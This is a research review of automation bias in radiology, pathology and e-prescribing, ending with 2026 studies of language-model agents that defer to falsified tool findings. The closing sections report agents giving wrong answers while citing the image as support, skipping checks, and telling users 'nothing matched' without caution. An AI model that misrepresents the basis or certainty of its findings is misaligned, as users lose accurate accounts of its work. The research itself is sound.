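This could explain much of the fall in detection in 2004. Across all 60 cases, the unaided readers had a *d′* of about 1.5. If readers of that ability gave a blank image the weight it had deserved in the original trial, their detection of unmarked cancers would fall from 46 to about 23 percent, close to the 21 percent observed. A blank image deserved less weight in the new set, where it only halved the odds of cancer, and a reader who knew this would have detected about 29 percent of the unmarked cancers. But the researchers deliberately did not tell readers that the aid would miss more cancers than before, and four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the same proportion.

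The calculation assumes that readers and the aid make independent errors, but they tended to miss the same cancers. The absence of a prompt should therefore have reassured readers less than the calculation suggests. The difference between the groups could also explain part of the fall. Still, a reader could miss many of these cancers without being careless.

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways in which the absence of a prompt could lead to an omission error. A reader may search an image less thoroughly when it has no prompts (reduced checking), or may find a suspicious feature but decide it is harmless because the aid has not prompted it (discounting). The instructions for using CAD forbid discounting, but *Computer Aided Detection* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues) cites observations of readers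 treating the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall someone.

A reader may also become stricter about borderline features before she sees any prompts, because she expects the aid to flag the ones that matter. A missing prompt then never changes her mind, so comparing her decisions before and after she sees the prompts would not reveal the aid's influence, and she might sincerely deny it. Requiring readers to commit to a decision before they see the prompts would not prevent this influence.

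None of these processes requires much trust in the aid. The group found that readers who said they mistrusted it could still do worse when it gave no prompt.

### Prompts that readers learn to dismiss

In one evaluation, the aid averaged 2.06 prompts per case. In ordinary screening, nearly all of these are false. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial in which standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. At these rates, a reader would see about 2,000 prompts for every five cancers.

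Dismissing a false prompt usually takes only a glance and does no harm, so readers get a lot of practice at it. They may then dismiss a correct prompt too, especially if it appears among several that are obviously false. This resembles the loss of compliance after false alarms. Missing a cancer this way is neither an omission error nor a commission error, because the aid was right and the reader overruled it.

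The 2008 reanalysis contains tentative evidence of this. Correct prompts helped less able readers recognise moderately difficult cancers, but made the most able 10 to 20 percent of readers more likely to misjudge some of the cancers prompted. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have distracted these readers, or that the readers may have seen so many false prompts that they learned to be less suspicious of a borderline feature when it was prompted. The analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs confirmation.

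False prompts may also contribute to omission errors. Alberdi and colleagues describe a study by Zheng's group in which seven radiologists read mammograms without prompts and with four sets of prompts that differed in how many cancers they missed and how many false marks they contained. Less accurate prompts led the radiologists to miss more cancers in unprompted areas. Research on alarms had suggested instead that false alarms might protect people from omission errors. Readers who have to examine and dismiss many prompts may have less time and attention for the rest of the image. But the less accurate prompts also missed more cancers, so the result does not show how much the false marks contributed.

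Evidence on false recalls is mixed. Taplin's group had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, they detected fewer of the visible cancers it had not prompted, but they also recalled fewer healthy women. Fenton's group reviewed screening of more than 200,000 women at 43 centres and found that more healthy women were recalled with CAD. Biopsies also increased, but cancer detection did not significantly improve. Radiologists may be more reluctant to dismiss a prompt in practice than in an experiment, because they may later have to explain why they ignored a mark on a real patient's cancer. If so, laboratory studies will underestimate commission errors.

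### Tracking readers' eyes

A more recent experiment, by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, measured how an AI system's misses and false prompts affected the same readers and recorded where they looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results. Ten readers judged mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI marked areas that it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The 60 cases analyzed included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases with false prompts.

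| Measure (median, where reported) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: share recalled | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases with false prompts: share recalled | 79% | 61% |
| Cancers the AI missed: fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Cancers the AI missed: seconds per fixation | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Omission errors rose sharply, while recalls of the falsely prompted cases fell. Chen's team concluded that readers can dismiss false prompts, and recommended setting AI systems to miss as few cancers as possible. They added that this should be done without adding prompts, because readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds over cases with none. The two goals conflict, since the usual way to make such a system miss fewer cancers is to have it mark more areas.

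The readers may have followed the AI's advice about the falsely prompted cases rather than dismissed it. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they worked alone, but only two did so after the AI had marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 percent. A worried reader would take a score of 10 percent to mean that the area is probably harmless. The researchers counted these marks as false alarms, but the marks may have reassured readers.

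The AI could also have produced both results by making readers generally less willing to recall women. Readers always saw each case without AI first, which may have affected how they judged it the second time.

The eye-tracking data are valuable because studies of omission errors rarely show what people looked at. For cancers that the AI missed, readers made about 6 percent fewer fixations per second, and each fixation was about 4 percent shorter, so they spent about a tenth less of their time fixating on the image. A proportional fall in detection would have taken it from 71 to about 64 percent, but it fell to 39 percent. Reduced looking may therefore explain only a small part of the additional omission errors. The rest would come from readers who looked at the cancer but did not register it, or who registered it and judged it harmless. This inference would fail if readers mainly looked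 less at the cancers themselves, which an average over whole images cannot show.

Screening can improve overall despite such a large drop in readers' detection of the cancers an AI misses. Suppose an AI flags 90 percent of cancers and readers' detection of the rest falls by 32 percentage points. Their overall detection will still improve if the AI raises their detection of the cancers it flags by more than about 3.6 points (0.1 × 32/0.9). In the Swedish trial, AI support increased detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Sánchez considers these benefits demonstrated, but notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with weak designs.

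### Aids that always give an answer

Some AI systems rate every image instead of marking suspicious areas. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

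These percentages do not show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy because, according to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare them with the radiologists' performance without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 percent of the images correctly on their own, the 60-point gap would consist of 20 points gained from correct suggestions and 40 points lost to wrong ones.

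Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right but a large one when it was wrong. This could be because experienced radiologists check more carefully or are less willing to defer to a computer. They may also get more information from an image, which would give them better grounds for overruling a wrong suggestion.

An experiment like this cannot produce omission errors caused by the AI's silence, because the AI always gives a rating. A radiologist who misses a cancer because the AI rated it too low has followed an explicit wrong recommendation, which is a commission error. Experiments with ratings can still test for action bias. If radiologists followed ratings that were too high more often than equally wrong ratings that were too low, a preference for acting might explain the difference.

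Dratsch suggested several remedies to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), including showing the probability of each AI output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. A probability could help a radiologist decide how much weight to give a rating or a prompt, but it can't help her with a cancer the AI has not marked unless the display also scores unmarked areas. The readers in Chen's experiment saw a score beside each prompt and still missed many of the unprompted cancers. Accountability might reduce both omission and commission errors, as it did in the flight task.

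### Switching from a right answer to a wrong one

To separate discounting the evidence from failing to check it, researchers can ask people for their own judgment before showing them the aid's advice. Someone who first gives the right answer and then switches to the aid's wrong one has evidently looked at the evidence, so she seems to have given the aid too much weight. How well this reasoning works depends on the experiment's details.

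In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images again with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a ten-second time limit. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold for one kind of genetic test.

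The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. In 29 of the 560 readings with AI, experts switched from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct side. In 38 readings, or about 7 percent, they switched from the correct side to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues gave this 7 percent as the rate of automation bias.

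The rate is a share of all 560 readings, but an expert could make this error only when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. If that was true of 112 readings, for example, experts made the error in 34 percent of the readings where it was possible.

However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. The experts never repeated the task without it, so the study does not show how often they would have changed their answers anyway. In the British mammography trial, readers made different recall decisions about the same case in about 28 percent of their paired readings, even though CAD had almost no average effect. Much of this variation was probably ordinary inconsistency.

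The two-week gap also weakens the inference about checking. An expert who studied an image carefully and judged it correctly in the first round may have only glanced at it in the second and accepted the AI's estimate. She would then have made the error because she failed to check.

### Measuring anchoring

Rosbach and colleagues also tested for anchoring by estimating how much the experts' final answers depended on their own first estimates and on the AI's. In a regression, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. On another measure, which runs from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its answer, the average was 0.51. They took these results as evidence of moderate anchoring.

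The same numbers could arise even if the experts had ignored the AI. Suppose that the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that an expert's first estimate, her second estimate and the AI's estimate each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Her second estimate will resemble the AI's because both resemble the truth. The regression would then give the AI's estimate a weight of

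30² / (2 × 30² + 15²) = 0.44,

although it had no influence on her. The other measure would average 0.5, because her second estimate would be as close to the AI's as to her own first one. Experts probably repeat some of their errors, which would lower these figures. The improvement in accuracy also suggests that they did use the AI. But without a second round of unaided estimates, the study cannot show how much.

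Even a true weight of 0.44 would not necessarily be a bias. If the expert and the AI are about equally accurate and make independent errors, the best estimate is close to the average of their ratings.

Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Hurried experts may have relied on the AI more, but their own first estimates were also less accurate, and less accurate estimates would predict their later answers less well even if their reliance on the AI hadn't changed. Experts moved to the wrong side of the threshold 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. Their average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

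### Advice right after the first answer

Kahn and colleagues' experiment with West Point cadets and members of the public comes closer to isolating the weight people give to advice, because participants received the advice immediately after giving their own answers. This sets *c* close to 1 in the three-stage model, although participants who expected advice may have tried less hard to get their first answer right.

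Someone can still give a correct first answer without having registered the evidence, because half of all guesses are right when there are only two possible answers. A person who switches after a lucky guess has not overridden anything she knew. Asking people how confident they were before they saw the advice would help to identify such guesses, as would asking which features of the aircraft they had seen. Manzey's group asked the latter kind of question about the readings in AutoCAMS.

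The researchers also reported that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in 44 and 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That comparison is misleading because it treats keeping a correct answer as rejecting advice, even when the AI agreed with the answer. The 516 cadet trials in the analysis match the expected number of all easier trials with AI advice, so they must include many in which the cadet had already given the answer that the AI recommended.

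Like the experiments with ratings, this one measured only commission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess omission errors because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Allowing revisions would not have been enough, since those participants were told that their team could not reach them and so had no reason to treat the lack of advice as information about the aircraft. An experiment that tested both errors would need an AI that flagged only hostile aircraft, so that participants could take its silence to mean that an aircraft was friendly.

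## Medication alerts that stay silent or warn without cause

An electronic prescribing system warns a doctor about medicines that could harm the patient and stays silent about the others, so she can reasonably take silence to mean that a prescription is safe. Its failures can therefore lead her into both omission and commission errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for both in the same people on the same task. They also measured how often participants made errors without alerts, a comparison missing for commission errors in the student flight task.

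The 120 participants were in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia. Each read nine fictional patient histories and prescribed from a list of medicines for each patient. One medicine on every list was clearly unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three. Students could open a standard Australian drug reference from the prescribing screen for independent evidence.

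In three scenarios, the system correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In three others, it missed the danger and warned about a safe medicine instead. In the remaining three, it gave no alerts, and the researchers told students this and advised them to use the drug reference. Each set had one scenario with three medicines, one with three medicines and an interruption, and one with eight medicines and more details about the patient.

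Students were told that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should trust the drug reference if it conflicted with an alert. The alerts were in fact wrong in half of the scenarios that included them.

In this task, a student made an omission error by prescribing the dangerous medicine and a commission error by withholding the safe one. A bias toward action would lead students to prescribe, so they would make more omission errors and fewer commission errors. Such a bias can't easily explain the commission errors, but students might have seen removing a medicine as the active response to a warning. Removal was also slightly easier, because anyone who kept the medicine had to give a reason.

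### Which error was worse?

| | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Incorrect alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| Rise in percentage points | 28.7 | 56.9 |
| Rise as a share of the responses that were correct without alerts | 56% | 61% |

When the alerts were wrong, omission errors were 13.5 percentage points more common than commission errors. Lyell and colleagues found this difference significant only in the interrupted scenarios. Without alerts, students rarely withheld the safe medicine but still missed about half of the dangers, so the high omission rate partly reflects how hard the dangers were to spot. Compared with these baselines, incorrect alerts added twice as many commission errors as omission errors.

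The rise in percentage points is also a flawed measure, because omission errors had less room to rise. Without alerts, students responded correctly to 50.9 percent of the dangerous medicines and 92.6 percent of the safe ones, so incorrect alerts could raise the error rates by at most those amounts. Incorrect alerts reduced correct responses by 56 percent for dangerous medicines (28.7/50.9) and 61 percent for safe ones (56.9/92.6). By this measure, a false warning misled students only slightly more than silence did. In the three-stage model, the chance of a correct response is a product, so correct responses would fall by the same share for both kinds of medicine if the alerts weakened one stage equally for both errors.

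Signal detection theory gives yet another answer, because by its measure silence moved students' cutoff for rejecting a medicine by about 0.8 standard deviations and a false warning moved it by about 1.8. A rational student could respond this unevenly, because a warning is rarer than silence and so provides more information. If the system flags the dangerous medicine in 95 of 100 lists of eight medicines, and one of the seven safe medicines in the other five lists, a warning multiplies the odds that a medicine is dangerous by 133, while silence divides them by about 20.

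The raw rates need to be converted into a measure that suits the question. A hospital that wants to know how many extra mistakes faulty alerts would cause needs the rise in percentage points. A psychologist who wants to know how strongly the alerts sway people who would otherwise have been right should look at the share of correct responses lost.

Lyell and colleagues reported that, compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors of all kinds by 58.8 percent and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6 percent. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* mistakenly presents these changes as the error rates with accurate and inaccurate alerts. The 86.6 percent figure is also somewhat high, because it compares total errors from 356 scenarios with incorrect alerts to total errors from 324 without alerts. The researchers had left out scenarios in which the planned interruption did not occur,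 and most of these were scenarios without alerts. Errors per scenario increased by about 70 percent.

Correct alerts helped a great deal, and students who received them missed only 8.3 percent of the dangers. If omission and commission errors count equally and students' behaviour stays the same, the alerts reduce the total number of errors as long as they are correct in more than two thirds of scenarios.

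### What students looked up

The prescribing system recorded which entries in the drug reference each student opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these records in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* to compare students' checking before omission and commission errors. They left out the interrupted scenarios because the interruption came while students were checking.

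| Situation | Opened the relevant entry | Error after opening it | Error without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, no alerts | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous medicine, system silent | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe medicine, false warning | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

Students who had not opened the relevant entry made both errors more often. When alerts were incorrect, this lack of checking preceded 168 of the 185 omission errors and 96 of the 147 commission errors.

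In each of the last two rows, the omission and commission error rates are the same, both for students who checked and for those who did not. Overall, 77 percent of students made the omission error and 65 percent made the commission error, and the whole gap corresponds to a difference in how often they opened the entry. One would expect this pattern if people save effort by giving up unprompted searches first.

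(The 65 percent is slightly lower than the rate of 67 percent in the 2017 analysis for the same scenarios. In 13 of the 240 scenarios the false warning never appeared, presumably because the student had not entered the medicine. The 2017 analysis counted these as commission errors. Some of the safe medicines that unaided students "withheld" may likewise have been ones they forgot. They also left out about 8 percent of the other safe medicines on their lists.)

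The fall in checking from 47.1 to 15.4 percent is good evidence that the alerts changed students' behaviour, because the same students worked with and without them. But less checking explains only part of the rise in omission errors. If students had opened the reference entry in 15.4 percent of scenarios and otherwise erred at the same rates as without alerts, omission errors would have risen from 47 to 54 percent, but they rose to 77 percent. By this calculation, less checking accounts for about 7 points of the 30-point rise. Using the error rates with incorrect alerts instead gives about 12 points.

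Most of the remaining rise came from students who did not open the entry. Such students missed 57.5 percent of the dangers when the alerts were off and 82.8 percent when the alerts were on but silent. With the alerts on, they may have thought less carefully about the patient's history, which is also independent evidence, but the log would not show this. Or they may have had a suspicion and dismissed it because no alert appeared. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, similarly suggests that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as positive evidence of safety. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The students who left the entry closed may also have differed between the conditions, because more of them may have felt sure of their own knowledge when the alerts were off.

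Commission errors need a different explanation. A lack of checking does not cause them by itself, because a student who neither checks nor receives a warning will normally prescribe the safe medicine. The false warning introduces the wrong answer, and checking gives the student a chance to reject it. The 2019 analysis did not report how often students looked up the same medicines when the system had not flagged them, so we can't tell from it whether the warnings made them check less or more.

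### Errors after checking

Nearly half of the students who opened the relevant entry still made the error, although the researchers had confirmed that the entries were clear and contained enough information. Lyell and colleagues compare this to Manzey's experiments, in which participants looked at information without registering it. Many omission errors may have little to do with the alerts. Even without alerts, students who opened the entry missed 35.4 percent of the dangers, because they had to find the relevant warning in the text and connect it with the patient's history. When the system stayed silent, the rate was 10.5 percentage points higher, but only 37 students' scenarios contributed to that rate, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

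Students who looked up a flagged medicine usually learned something from the entry. When students did not open the entry, they followed 91 percent of correct warnings and 83 percent of false ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. When they opened it, they followed 92 percent of correct warnings but only 46 percent of false ones. One student who kept a falsely flagged medicine explained that the drug information listed no interaction.

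The 51 commission errors made after students opened the entry could still include cases of discounting. A student might have found nothing in the entry to support the warning but trusted the system anyway, despite the instruction to believe the reference. Others might have skimmed the entry or mistaken an irrelevant caution for the reason for the warning. Unlike Manzey's group, the researchers did not ask participants what they had read, so anywhere from none to all of the 51 errors could have involved knowingly overriding the reference.

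In scenarios where students opened at least one entry, those who made omission errors spent 24.7 percent of their time on the reference, compared with 28.4 percent for those who avoided them. With incorrect alerts, students who made commission errors spent 23.6 percent of their time on it, compared with 29.7 percent for those who didn't. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused the errors. But, as in AutoCAMS, students may have read for longer because they had noticed a problem.

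The study also did not test the two errors independently, because every scenario in which the alerts missed a danger contained a false warning about another medicine. That warning may have drawn students' attention away from the dangerous medicine, and some students may have assumed that it had identified the only problem on the list. The fall in checking to 15.4 percent may therefore be larger than a missing alert alone would cause. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that this design prevents them from fully separating the effects of checking on each error.

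### Did the same students make both errors?

Lyell and colleagues did not report how often a student made both errors in the same scenario. But they tested whether one error was more common than the other, and that test depends on how many students made only one of them. Readers can recover the missing counts from the test's *p* values and the totals for each error.

| Scenario with incorrect alerts | Both errors | Omission only | Commission only | Neither |
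|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medicines, no interruption | 71 | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| Eight medicines | 60 | 30 | 17 | 13 |

The correlation between omission and commission errors is 0.24 in the first scenario and 0.09 in the second. If the errors were unrelated, a correlation at least as large as the first would occur only once or twice in 100 experiments, but one as large as the second could easily occur by chance. Each student had one opportunity to make each error. Under those conditions, even if students' tendencies to make the two errors were perfectly correlated and had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the expected correlation between the errors would be only about 0.21.

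These results somewhat support a link between the errors, though not necessarily a general trait of vigilance. A student who discovers that a warning is false learns that the system is unreliable, and may then look more closely at the other medicines. In that case, avoiding the commission error would help her avoid the omission error.

### Longer lists, interruptions and mental effort

Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model predicts that extra demands on attention will increase both errors, but in this experiment they increased neither. When alerts were incorrect, omission errors fell from 79.2 percent with three medicines to 75.0 percent with eight, and commission errors fell from 69.2 to 64.2 percent. The reported *p* values imply that the longer lists raised neither error by more than about five points. With the interruption, omission errors were almost unchanged and commission errors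 were 9.7 points lower, but the latter difference was not significant.

Neither error changed, but this is weak evidence for a shared cause because the manipulations may have been too mild to affect them. Without alerts, students missed 45.8 percent of the dangers when the list had three medicines and 48.3 percent when it had eight. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the two levels of complexity were too similar. The longer lists did increase the share of unaided students who withheld the safe medicine, from 3.3 to 12.5 percent, but a longer list also makes it easier to forget an item.

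The interruption was also mild. Students had to find three pieces of information and calculate a dose, and their partly completed orders were still on the screen when they returned. They had no time limit and no second task to do at the same time, unlike the students who tracked a target in the flight task.

Students spent 33.6 percent of their time on the drug reference when a scenario listed three medicines and 19.5 percent when it listed eight. The longer scenarios took about twice as long, so students spent roughly the same total time on the reference although they had more than twice as many medicines to check. They were still about as likely to open the entry that mattered as with the shorter lists, which may be why their errors did not increase.

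In 2018, the group published an analysis of cognitive load, the mental effort the task required. Its main result, as Lyell and colleagues summarise it, was that students who made omission errors experienced significantly lower load than students who did not. This fits the idea that students missed dangers because they put less effort into looking for them. If they had been overwhelmed, one would expect their load to be higher. However, students who found a danger also had to decide what to do about it, which may have added to their load.

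There was no such difference for commission errors. Rejecting a false warning requires thought about only one medicine, so a student's effort over a whole scenario should matter less for commission errors. The result could also arise if some students thought carefully about false warnings but still trusted the system and obeyed them.

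## Language models that rely on a tool's findings

A person can miss a contradiction because she never opened the reading or drug reference that would have revealed it. A language model that receives the evidence together with the aid's finding processes all of it before starting to answer. If the model still follows a wrong finding, the cause cannot be a failure to open the evidence. Skitka's written scenarios also supplied all the readings, but they explained what each one meant, whereas a model has to work that out.

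In the three-stage model, *c* is 1 when the input contains all the evidence, so errors must come from a low *r* or a high *w*. Two studies from 2026 apply ideas from automation bias research to this situation, treating the language model as the user and a software tool as the aid.

### False findings about medical images

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested four Claude models as agents, which can call software tools and use the results. Each agent answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images from the image alone, then answered them again after receiving a false finding. In one condition, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the agent could call. In another, the agent received the same claim as a quotation from a radiologist.

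Unlike Rosbach and colleagues, the researchers counted commission errors only among cases the agent had first answered correctly.

| Model, in the vendor's order | Correct from the image alone | Changed to the wrong answer after the tool's finding | Changed to the wrong answer after the radiologist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 15 of 18 (83%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
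| Sonnet 5 | 75% | 3 of 15 (20%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Opus 5 | 72% | 1 of 13 (8%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

The more advanced models seldom followed the tool, but all four usually followed the radiologist. The models that followed the tool least had the lowest accuracy on their own, so better image reading does not explain the trend. These models may simply have ignored the tool. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, while Haiku 4.5 did so in only 4 of 20.

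Roy and colleagues warn that their design cannot show whether the source of the finding caused the difference. The agent received the tool's finding as structured data after asking for it, but it received the radiologist's as prose that it could not decline. Sonnet 5 called the tool, and so received the false finding, in only 8 of its 15 cases. Its error rate was 37.5 percent in those 8 cases and 20 percent across all 15.

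Other experiments found the opposite pattern. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models corrupted calculation results. The models adopted 40 percent of them when they came from a tool the models had called, but only 2 percent when a user supplied them. For web searches, the source made little difference. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) also found that models adopted more wrong arithmetic answers from a tool than from a user. The imaging result therefore does not show that models generally treat people's judgment as better than machines'.

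Deferring to the radiologist may also have been reasonable. Opus 5 was right in 72 percent of cases on its own. If it assumed that a radiologist would be right in 90 percent of cases and that their errors were independent, then when the two disagreed, the odds that the radiologist was right would be (0.9/0.1) × (0.28/0.72) = 3.5, or a chance of about 78 percent. Switching to the radiologist's answer would be the better choice unless Opus 5 could tell which of its own answers were reliable.

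Some of the correct first answers were probably lucky guesses. If all five of Opus 5's wrong answers were guesses, about five of its 13 correct answers would be guesses too. But it abandoned ten correct answers after the quotation, so lucky guesses would account for at most about half of those changes.

When the agents changed a correct answer to a wrong one, they almost never mentioned the conflict and usually cited the image as support. In one case, Opus 5 first described both sides of the diaphragm as normally domed, then reported that the dome shape was lost, in agreement with the radiologist. This resembles the pilots' phantom memories of an engine fire and is just as ambiguous. The model may have processed the image differently after the quotation, or it may have produced a description to fit an answer the quotation had already determined.

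### Assurances and warnings about code

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that audit computer code for security flaws. They used pairs of functions, one flawed and one that programmers had repaired. A static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it, supplied notes about each function. The researchers then falsified some of the notes, either to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or to report an existing check as missing (a false warning). The model always received the code itself, which contradicted the false notes.

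The table gives the results for the first model they tested, deepseek-chat.

| Function and false note | Correct verdicts with true notes | Correct verdicts with the false note | Answers that disputed a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, with a false assurance | 75% | 64% | 28% |
| Repaired, with a false warning | 67% | 79% | 80% |

False assurances led the model to miss flaws, while false warnings made its verdicts more accurate. After a warning, the model usually went to the flagged line, found the check and judged the function safe. After an assurance, it more often repeated the claim and moved on to other code.

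Liu and Gao then registered a prediction and tested it on seven more models. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings moved verdicts away from "vulnerable" by 6 points. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. The pattern did not hold for every model. Qwen-plus disputed assurances somewhat more often than warnings, and another model flagged so many functions that neither kind of false note moved its verdicts.

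Action bias would produce the opposite asymmetry, since a model biased toward reporting problems should follow the warnings. The wording of the prompt might explain part of the observed asymmetry. The prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code" but added that it did not examine other functions. A model that relied on this description had good reason to treat an assured operation as safe, but less reason to treat a warning as proof of a flaw, because another function might contain the missing check. But such a model would accept the warning and still clear the function, whereas deepseek-chat disputed the warning in 80 percent of its answers.

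### An assurance is a message

A model that misses a flaw after a tool falsely reports "no problem found" makes a commission error, like a radiologist who follows a rating that is too low. That report is an explicit message, whereas silence is a message only if the user reads it as "all clear". The asymmetry that Liu and Gao found is therefore between two kinds of commission error.

In a side experiment closer to the case where a tool says nothing about a flaw, they deleted the false assurances, leaving a list of operations with no comment on the flawed ones. Accuracy on these functions did not improve, which suggests that the false assurances may have done little harm beyond removing the correct warning in the true notes. For deepseek-chat, true notes had raised detection of flaws by about 6 points over no notes, although this gain was not significant. Losing the correct warning could then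 account for roughly half of the 11-point fall from 75 to 64 percent.

An empty search result is more than no output at all but less than an assurance that nothing exists. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had agents query commercial databases that returned zero results for search terms the databases did not recognise. The agents told the user that nothing matched in 41 percent of 94 such cases, and in 28 percent they did so without any caution. They tried another term in only 11 cases.

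The wording of an empty result also affects whether agents overstate it. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a tool that searched only the first million characters of a document but reported "Searched the FULL text". Every answer based on that wording overstated what the search had established, compared with 8 percent when the wording disclosed the limit and told the agent how to handle it. The agents could not see the rest of the document, so they had no evidence against the tool's claim, and their mistakes would not count as automation bias under the criterion of Jovchevski and colleagues.

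### Can the models check, and do they?

It may be harder to show that a check is missing than to find one that is present. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to verify the notes. It refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false warnings. Among 57 pairs of functions, it refuted every false assurance in 36 of the flawed versions (63 percent) and every false warning in 48 of the repaired ones (84 percent). That gap is much smaller than in the audits, where the model disputed a note in 28 percent of its answers on flawed functions and 80 percent on repaired ones. The two measures differ, but they suggest that the model often failed to test assurances that it could have refuted.

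Liu and Gao call this "a failure to look", which could mislead because the code was already in the input. The model did not need to fetch any evidence, but it could still skip comparing a note with the code in its written reasoning.

Kawada and Kellis found an extreme version of the same gap. They gave 12 models logic problems with proposed solutions that broke at least one stated condition. When asked only to judge the solutions, 11 of the models rejected at least 90 percent of them. When asked to solve the problems, the models adopted between 93 and 100 percent of the solutions they had rejected.

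The models may not have repeated the check while solving the problem. In the same study's science problems, ten of the 12 models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) allowed for working. Gemma-4-31B, an exception, adopted 45 percent of wrong answers when it wrote least and 21 percent when it wrote most. Writing more may have prevented errors, or the model may have written more on problems where it had already detected a conflict.

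In other cases, models did identify the contradiction. Yang and colleagues examined the full reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the final answer was a corrupted calculation. They found a mention of a conflict in 88 percent of one model's runs and 96 percent of the other's, and the correct value in 73 and 64 percent, respectively. This looks like the discounting that was so rare in AutoCAMS, but the models may have been following a sensible rule, since code that runs without an error rarely gets arithmetic wrong. The written reasoning also may not show what produced the answer.

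A model can follow a source without giving it excessive weight. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) separated the strength of the evidence in a text and an image from the weight a model gave each. Models could weight the image more heavily and still follow the text if the text contained stronger evidence. The imaging agents may likewise have switched because they extracted only weak evidence from the image.

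Language models' uneven use of long inputs may be their closest counterpart to human inattention. Models tend to make less use of information far from either end of an input, an effect usually called *lost in the middle*. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports this effect for inputs up to about half the length a model can accept. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) found that models neglected later information even in inputs of 50 sentences. Such neglect would lower *r* in the three-stage model. Neither study of automation bias in models tested whether moving the evidence affected deference.

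The argument about supplied evidence does not apply when an agent has to request more evidence. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small models a tool that predicted the category of a research paper. A separate call returned a score designed to flag unreliable predictions. The largest model could make six calls per paper but made exactly one call in 83 percent of cases, and its answers matched the tool's at least 97 percent of the time. An agent that never requests the score has skipped a check, much like a student who leaves a reading unopened. Unlike the Claude models, these models deferred to the tool more as they got larger.

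### Which interventions helped

Roy and colleagues had limited success when they told their agents to verify the tool's findings against the image. Haiku 4.5's commission errors fell from 83 to 50 percent, and errors also fell for both Sonnet models, but no change was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Liu and Gao rewrote each assurance as a claim still to be verified. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent, but on new functions the gain was only 7 points and was not significant. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note did not help, even when that line contradicted the note. Skitka had proposed making gauges more noticeable, but making the evidence more noticeable was not enough here, at least for this model.

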